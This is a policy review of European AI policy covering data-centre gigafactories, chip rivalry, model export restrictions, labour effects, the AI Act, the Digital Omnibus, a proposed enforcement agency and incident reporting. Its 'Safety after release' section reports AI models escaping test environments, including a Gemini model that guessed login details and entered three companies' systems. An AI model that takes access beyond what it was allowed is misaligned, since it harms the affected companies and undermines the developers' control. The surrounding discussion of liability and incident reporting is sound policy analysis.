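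Demand is the weaker part of the plan. Interface found that only leading AI developers such as OpenAI, xAI and Google generate workloads on the scale that gigafactories aim to attract, and that Europe has just one such developer, Mistral. Operators are therefore unlikely to find a single large customer and would have to combine many smaller ones. Gaia-X, an EU-sponsored alternative to American cloud services, is a discouraging precedent, as Martens described its take-up as weak.

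The tender tries to deal with this problem by having public authorities buy some of the computing time as a "strategic anchor customer", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*. Operators must still finance construction upfront and find buyers for the remaining computing time. The public purchases make the investment safer, but they could hide a lack of commercial demand for some years.

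In September 2026 Draghi published a new essay, which Feng (2026) summarised for the Chinese news outlet Yicai in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. Draghi still wants large data centres, but he calls scattered demand the main obstacle. Investors want long contracts, while European companies often buy compute a year at a time. Nscale, a data-centre company operating in Europe, sells most of its capacity to American buyers. Draghi proposes that large companies combine their orders, as ASML, Capgemini and others have begun to do with Mistral. This focus on demand brings him closer to Martens's 2024 criticism.

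### Permits and electricity

A Bruegel policy brief of 10 September 2026 argues that capital alone will not close the compute gap. It calls for faster permits, grid access and "output-side sovereignty tools", as opposed to support for inputs such as chips. According to Draghi's figures, as summarised by Feng, a data centre takes 24 months to build in the US and 42 in Germany, mainly because permits and grid connections take longer. If chips age as fast as Martens assumed, an 18-month delay sets a developer back about two generations of hardware.

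Total electricity supply seems a smaller problem than connecting data centres to the grid. Kapoor reports that data centres could account for around 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030. But their demand is concentrated in a few places, and one planned German site would draw as much power as 600,000 households.

The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World, so consumption would grow by roughly 16% a year. The projection is based on governments' stated policies, and companies will not build every project they have announced.

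*Fast energy*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), warns that Europe could become an "energy-constrained AI follower" because its power costs more and its grids and permits are slow. *Feeding the beast* (2026), from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), is more hopeful and suggests placing AI infrastructure where energy is available. The Nordic countries look attractive on that basis. Draghi estimates that an AI data centre in Sweden costs only about a tenth more than one in China. But grid capacity could run short even in the Nordic countries. The International Energy Agency found that planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support.

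### Nvidia, Huawei and DeepSeek

García-Herrero and Martens examine the rivalry between the US and China in Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Using chip-sales data from the research group Epoch AI, they report that Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips but as much as two thirds of computing capacity.

Those two shares imply that an Nvidia chip has, on average, about twice the capacity of the others. For every 100 chips, Nvidia's 50 supply about 67% of the capacity, or 1.33% each, and the other 50 supply 33%, or 0.67% each. The ratio is sensitive to rounding, and would be 1.5 if Nvidia's share of capacity were 60%.

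The ratio also doesn't compare Nvidia with Huawei, because "the others" include chips that Google and Amazon designed. Each group mixes old and new models, and sales data cannot show which chips are running or how well the software uses them.

The paper is mainly about software. Nvidia gives developers its CUDA platform for free, and programs written for it run best on Nvidia's chips. As more developers use CUDA, the code written for it improves, which attracts more developers. Huawei has a rival platform, CANN, and announced in August 2025 that it would make the toolkit open source. It also offers a plug-in that lets programs written in PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, run on its Ascend chips. DeepSeek helps Huawei by designing its models to work on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

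García-Herrero and Martens conclude that China could now close the software gap but may still fail to do so. Some of their evidence is thin. They cite a pseudonymous Medium post for Nvidia's profit margin of 70–80%. They support the statement that developers "continue to report" serious problems with CANN with a *Financial Times* article from September 2024, almost a year before Huawei opened the toolkit. Their evidence of DeepSeek's popularity is its ranking on OpenRouter, which covers only a small part of the market. But more recent evidence supports them on DeepSeek. TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

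Epoch AI's later work suggests that hardware remains the larger problem for China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch, the gap exists because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

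However, two sites are a poor measure of the compute gap between two countries. Based on Abecassis and colleagues' compute shares, China has a fifth of America's total, a much smaller gap than the one between Horinger and Colossus 2.

Europe has no globally important designer of AI chips and no equivalent of CUDA. Its strength is in equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuits on chips. García-Herrero and Martens call Europe an indispensable supplier to a race in which it isn't a full contestant, and argue that most of the value goes to those who control chip design and software. Even so, Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43% higher than a year earlier, helped by the chip-machine maker ASML, according to The Straits Times' *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (2026). The same article counts only one European model among the top 64. These figures show that Europe can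 gain from AI without a leading model, although output data for one country and one month cannot show how profits are divided along the supply chain.

### Limits on access to models

Companies that build below the frontier need a model made by someone else. In 2024 Martens thought that freely available models would limit Europe's dependence on American companies. Since then both the US and China have moved to restrict access to models.

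According to The Future Society, a US export-control directive on 12 June 2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off non-American access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare reported that the models returned on 1 July. A European company that relied on them would have lost service without warning for almost three weeks. Another US rule, which took effect in November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

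Two short Bruegel pieces discuss these changes. The first, a First Glance of 7 September, argues that the spread of AI models is essentially uncontrollable but that the US is trying to force a split with China, which leaves US allies with no good choice. The second, from 19 October, covers a move by China to restrict foreign use of its models and suggests that Europe may need to do more to develop its own.

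These judgements about policy do not measure Europe's exposure. That would require data on how many European firms depend on each model and how quickly they could switch. Exposure also depends on the type of restriction. A Chinese restriction on open models would mainly affect future versions, because companies can keep running the models they have already downloaded. An American company can immediately switch off a model that runs on its own servers.

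### Jobs and productivity

Bruegel's work on employment starts from *exposure*, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. In *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*, Laura Nurski and Nina Ruer (2024) applied exposure scores to European employment data. They found that women, highly educated workers and younger workers tend to hold the more exposed jobs.

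Exposure scores don't predict job losses. Suppose AI lets an accountant do half of her tasks in half the time. Her week's work then takes three quarters of a week, so she can produce a third more. If clients want no more accounting than before, the firm needs a quarter fewer accountants, but if lower prices lead clients to buy a third more, it needs as many as before. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Exposure scores also don't indicate whether the firm will adopt AI.

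The European Investment Bank estimated in 2026 that AI adoption raises labour productivity by an average of 4% in firms that adopt it. If those firms accounted for a third of output, the direct effect on the whole economy would be a little over 1%. Firms could use the gain to produce more, raise wages or employ fewer people.

Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski (2026) draw on the same bank's investment report in *Europe’s position in the global AI landscape* to argue that Europe is well placed to gain from the spread of AI because of its industrial base and growing number of digital adopters. This supports the part of Martens's 2024 argument that remains most convincing, that firms can become more productive using models built by others. Draghi cites a European Central Bank projection that fast adoption would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output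 relative to labour and capital combined). Over ten years that would amount to 3–4%. This projection covers the whole economy over time, so its similarity to the 4% estimate for firms adopting AI today is a coincidence.

The data centres themselves will create few permanent jobs. The German site in Kapoor's example would employ around 120 people.

### Start-up finance and economic security

Martens, like the Draghi report, puts the EU's share of AI start-up funding at 6%. In the first half of 2024 that was about $2.1 billion of more than $35 billion worldwide. He says Europe does better in AI patents and in training researchers, but that both tend to move to the US. A few very large funding rounds can shift the share from one half-year to the next, and the figure doesn't show whether Europe lacks investors or companies worth investing in.

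A Bruegel working paper of July 2026 proposes a World Trade Organization agreement on semiconductors to manage security risks while governments increasingly use trade as a weapon.

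## Assessments of EU digital law and AI safety rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use, which suits a tool built for one purpose, such as screening job applicants, but not a foundation model, which has no single intended use. J. Scott Marcus described this mismatch in Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023), published while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the act.

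By then the Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to identify foreseeable risks, test the model and document it. Marcus supported these duties but thought that imposing them in full on every developer would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He proposed full duties only for "systemic" models, which regulators could identify before release by their training data, compute and investment, and later by downloads or revenue. Smaller developers would still have to test their models, though less extensively, because the models could end up in high-risk products.

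| Marcus's recommendation, July 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Heavier duties for systemic models | Included, with training compute as the test |
| Mandatory incident reporting for systemic models | Included |
| Amend copyright law to say when developers must pay for training data | Not included; developers must summarise their data and follow existing copyright law |

The two matches don't show that Marcus influenced the Act. He thanked Kai Zenner for extensive feedback and cited Zenner's paper on foundation models. Martens describes Zenner as one of the Act's co-architects in the Parliament, so either man could have influenced the other.

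Martens assessed the final text in Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* in March 2024. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Martens wrote that no available model reached this threshold, but the estimate he gives for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, is twice the threshold. Meta's Llama 2, at 8 × 10²³, was well below it.

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it reflects a model's cost better than its danger. Martens pointed out that smaller models can be just as versatile and are usually less accurate, so they aren't necessarily safer. Developers also connect models to other software through apps and plug-ins, and a regulator who examines only the model will miss risks that come from the combination.

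His main complaint was legal uncertainty. If an online travel agency adds an AI application to its website, for example, the Act leaves unclear whether the agency or the application's provider is the "deployer" with legal duties. The Commission's new AI Office had to settle such questions in more than a dozen implementing acts and guidelines.

Martens's list included a code of practice for general-purpose models, which he mentioned only in passing. It has since become the main guide to what the Act requires of leading developers. According to *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), the code calls for developers to report how they evaluated a model, how they assessed systemic risks and how they handle incidents. They must also disclose the conditions of their *red-teaming*, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The underlying legal duties began in August 2025, and the AI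 Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### Who gains from lighter rules

Bruegel published its memos to the incoming EU leadership in September 2024, when companies were still waiting for much of this guidance. A month later Martens urged the EU to implement the Act quickly and in a way that helps companies adopt AI, with "a razor-sharp focus on pro-innovation guidelines" and the shortest possible period of uncertainty.

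The Commission went further on 19 November 2025, when it proposed a package of amendments to EU digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. Bruegel published Mariniello's response, *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), the next day. He calls the package deregulation because the Commission's word "simplification" implies that nobody loses any protection.

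The two goods in Mariniello's framework are productivity and "digital fairness", which covers privacy, online safety, cybersecurity and similar protections. A reform has an *efficiency effect* if the total of the two grows, and a *distributive effect* if either shrinks.

Suppose an economy scores 50 on both productivity and fairness. One reform removes duplicate paperwork, which raises productivity to 55 and leaves fairness at 50. Another lets companies use more personal data, which raises productivity to 60 but lowers fairness to 45. Both reforms lift the total from 100 to 105, but the second leaves the people whose data companies use worse off. These scores are invented, and Mariniello offers no common unit for productivity and privacy. His framework can therefore help identify a trade-off, but not determine whether it is worth making.

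The Omnibus contains both kinds of reform. Mariniello welcomes automatic privacy signals from browsers, which would spare users repeated cookie requests. He is more critical of the plan to loosen the rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. AI developers would get cheaper training data, while the people described in it would bear the risk of being re-identified. The Commission maintained that its measures preserve the same standard of protection.

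Small companies could gain from less paperwork. Mariniello cites estimates from the Draghi report that complying with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), costs up to €500,000 a year for a small or medium-sized company and €10 million for a large one. Much of this cost is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on smaller firms. He also cites a study that found that markets for web technology became more concentrated after the law took effect.

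Other costs result from protections working as intended. In another study, a consent requirement cut an online travel intermediary's recorded users by 12.5%. In a third, removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raised costs by 8–10%. Mariniello therefore rejects Draghi's use of a 20% increase in data costs as evidence that the GDPR is badly designed. The law limits data collection on purpose, and European companies will always pay more for data than American ones if Europeans keep stronger privacy rights.

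#### The missing evidence

The Commission published no impact assessments with its Omnibus proposals, arguing that the proposals were too urgent. An assessment would normally estimate the economic, social and environmental effects, including who loses. Mariniello asks for at least a short analysis of these effects when a full one is impossible, and for indicators that allow a later check. He also objects to setting a target for reducing burdens before knowing which ones are useful.

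The Commission was no more candid when it was adding rules. Mariniello examined the impact assessments for 14 significant digital proposals since 2019 and found that none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth. This is some of the best evidence in the brief because it shows that the Commission promises gains without losers whether it is adding rules or removing them.

He is less convincing when he questions the AI Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems. He argues that developers already compete on accuracy, so the market should reward it. But when an employer buys software to screen job applicants, much of the harm from an error falls on the applicants it wrongly rejects. Competition for the employer's business may not protect them.

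Martens and Mariniello disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Unclear rules raise costs without protecting anyone, so Mariniello could accept much of Martens's case on efficiency grounds. They differ more over the goal. Martens judges the AI Act mainly by whether companies can innovate and adopt AI, whereas Mariniello thinks part of the gap with the United States reflects what Europeans want. He supports this with surveys in which Germans value privacy more than Americans do, which is thin evidence for the preferences of the whole EU.

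#### What the EU decided

The AI part of the Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission originally wanted to link the start of these duties to the availability of technical standards, according to a Council of the EU document.

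The delay only partly meets Martens's demand. Companies no longer have to comply before the standards exist, and they have firm dates to plan for. But they will wait at least 16 months longer to see how authorities apply the rules to stand-alone systems. The delay also has a distributive effect on people subject to those systems, of the kind Mariniello wanted the Commission to acknowledge.

### An independent enforcement agency

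The Commission proposes EU laws, negotiates trade agreements and enforces the main digital rules against American companies. In September 2025, Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* argued that this combination exposes the Commission to blackmail. It proposed that an independent agency take over enforcement of the DMA, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on illegal and harmful content online.

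Six months later, Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) examined the idea at greater length and recommended an agency for the DSA alone. The DMA overlaps with competition law, so having different bodies enforce them would make investigations harder to coordinate. The AI Act is still changing, and the Commission needs people with enforcement experience to help rewrite it. The Act requires a review in 2029 of whether an agency is needed.

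Under the proposal, the agency would supervise the largest platforms and search engines. It would request information, inspect and audit companies, decide whether they had broken the law, and impose fines and remedies. The Commission would still designate the companies and could have the final say on broad principles. The model is the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will have about 400 staff for 40 financial groups. At the same ratio of ten staff each, the 21 designated services would require 210, in line with the brief's estimate of 200–250.

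#### Would independence stop the threats?

The brief uses a simple game between the EU and the US to explain why an agency might help. Suppose that enforcing a rule is worth 3 to the EU and costs the US 2, and that a trade war costs each side another 4. (The brief uses symbols, and these numbers are only an illustration.)

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −1, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
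| EU does not enforce | EU −4, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

The US has no reason to retaliate after the EU enforces, because a tariff would increase its loss from 2 to 6. But if it convinces the Commission that it will retaliate anyway, the Commission does better by giving in (0) than by enforcing (−1). An agency removes the Commission's option to give in, so the US can no longer gain from its threat and should eventually stop carrying it out.

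The argument is weakest in assuming that the US will eventually drop its tariffs. If the US keeps them despite the cost, the EU ends up with −1 and would have been better off giving in. The US could also press EU lawmakers to weaken the DSA or abolish the agency. Making a regulator independent does not prevent threats either. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened retaliation over an investigation of the social network X by Britain's Ofcom, whose investigations the British government does not control. The brief calls such threats empty, but little time had passed to test that claim when it was published.

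The main legal objection is based on the *Meroni doctrine*, from a 1958 court ruling, which limits how much discretion EU institutions can delegate. Later judgments relaxed it, and the Anti-Money Laundering Authority already has the power to fine banks. According to the brief, Commission guidance increasingly defines what the DSA requires, which makes the agency's decisions more technical. But deciding whether a platform has done enough about disinformation still involves political judgement, and a company could challenge a fine on that basis.

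#### Evidence of political pressure

The brief acknowledges that there is no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced these laws incorrectly. It relies instead on cases where the Commission gave way on other policies, such as a digital levy it suspended in 2021 under US pressure, and on studies of other regulators. In one study, American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them.

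Küsters's *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* provides more direct figures, on the DMA. Overall enforcement activity rose by 18% after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, but formal decisions fell by 37%. This is consistent with political caution, though the number of decisions also depends on when investigations finish. The figures also concern a law that the brief would leave with the Commission, which later made its Android measures binding in July 2026.

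Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) describes a rival plan by Koomen and Zenner that would go further than Bruegel's. It would start with a temporary cooperation forum, then replace the forum with a Digital Enforcement Agency, which would become fully independent after a change to the EU treaties. National governments have resisted giving up powers and paying for a new body. Bruegel's plan avoids treaty change but would still take three to four years.

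### Safety after release

In 2026 several AI models broke out of test environments and reached real computer systems. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed login details that it apparently took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents.

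Bruegel published three short pieces on AI safety that autumn. The first, *Europe still needs to do more to provide real artificial intelligence reassurance*, appeared two days before Google's disclosure. It argues that EU rules focus on assessing risks before a product reaches the market, and that Europe also needs more supervision and liability for harm after release.

A longer policy brief in June had proposed lighter advance duties in exchange for stronger monitoring, judicial review and a liability system specific to AI, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026). So far the EU has done more to lighten advance duties than to introduce the measures meant to balance them. It has postponed the high-risk duties, but the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The original Omnibus proposal would also have dropped the requirement for a harmonised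 monitoring plan after release, contrary to what the September piece recommends.

The revised Product Liability Directive is still on schedule and covers software and AI products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove negligence, and a court can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. Companies may also have to disclose technical records. But the directive compensates only individuals, and it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. An AI-specific law could fill those gaps.

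Neither approach fits the autumn incidents well. The models harmed companies during their developers' own tests, so liability for products already on sale would not clearly help the victims. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the renewed debate on liability includes harm during testing and before commercial release. Any new law would have to cover that stage explicitly.

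The second piece, *Why AI goes rogue and what can be done about it* (27 October), discusses technical, political and behavioural responses and concludes that they cannot eliminate the risk. The AI Act already requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, test them against attack and protect them from intruders. If some failures are unavoidable, authorities also need to learn about them quickly.

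The third piece, *Europe should lead on a global AI incident reporting compact* (9 November), proposes a "common floor" for sharing information about AI failures between countries. The AI Act already requires reporting for systemic-risk models and, under Article 73, for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The Commission has published a draft template for Article 73 reports, according to Agence Europe. The compact would add international reach.

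The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was already developing a framework for reporting AI incidents when Marcus recommended drawing on it in 2023. The finished version, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, has 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. Shared criteria make reports comparable, but the framework doesn't oblige anyone to submit them.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act's reporting duties covered OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future ones. Europe would be better placed to lead a compact if it first ensured that its own law covered such incidents.

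These three pieces identify gaps in the law, but like Bruegel's other short pieces they offer more judgement than evidence. The 2025 First Glance proposed an enforcement agency for three laws, but the argument in the full policy brief supported an agency for only one. The September and November pieces are also First Glances, and their proposals may need similar narrowing after longer study.

### China, the United States and global rules

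Europe has long hoped that other countries will copy its digital rules, a process known as the *Brussels effect*. Martens thought in 2024 that this could help the AI Act, because developers would have less reason to leave Europe if other countries adopted similar rules, and a European seal of approval might attract customers. He also saw a risk that expensive duties for large models would confine European start-ups to small ones.

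Christoph explains how the effect could work without laws outside the EU. A developer that must prepare a safety report for the EU can write it for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere will also accept. If writing for both costs little more, European requirements can become the common standard for these reports. This gives the EU influence over documentation, but it doesn't make other governments enforce the same limits.

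A Bruegel analysis of 10 September 2026 describes China's different approach, which combines control at home with the spread of Chinese AI abroad. Another, from 20 October, argues that Beijing plans to export its AI rules and models before its chips. That order makes sense while Huawei's chip production is limited, because foreign companies can run open Chinese models on Nvidia hardware. It is less clear that countries using Chinese models will also adopt Chinese rules. Tracking which governments write Chinese standards into their laws or public contracts would be the best test.

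The EU's influence also depends on whether it enforces its rules under pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the DSA. The US later asked for concessions on digital regulation in return for lower steel tariffs, and Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, called this blackmail. If the Commission trades enforcement for tariff relief, other governments will have less reason to copy European law.

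The AI Act is already facing its first serious test. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, and Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. An agreement on incident reporting might be easier to reach than one limiting AI development, because governments would only have to share information. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all American, so an agreement without the United States could miss many of the most important reports.
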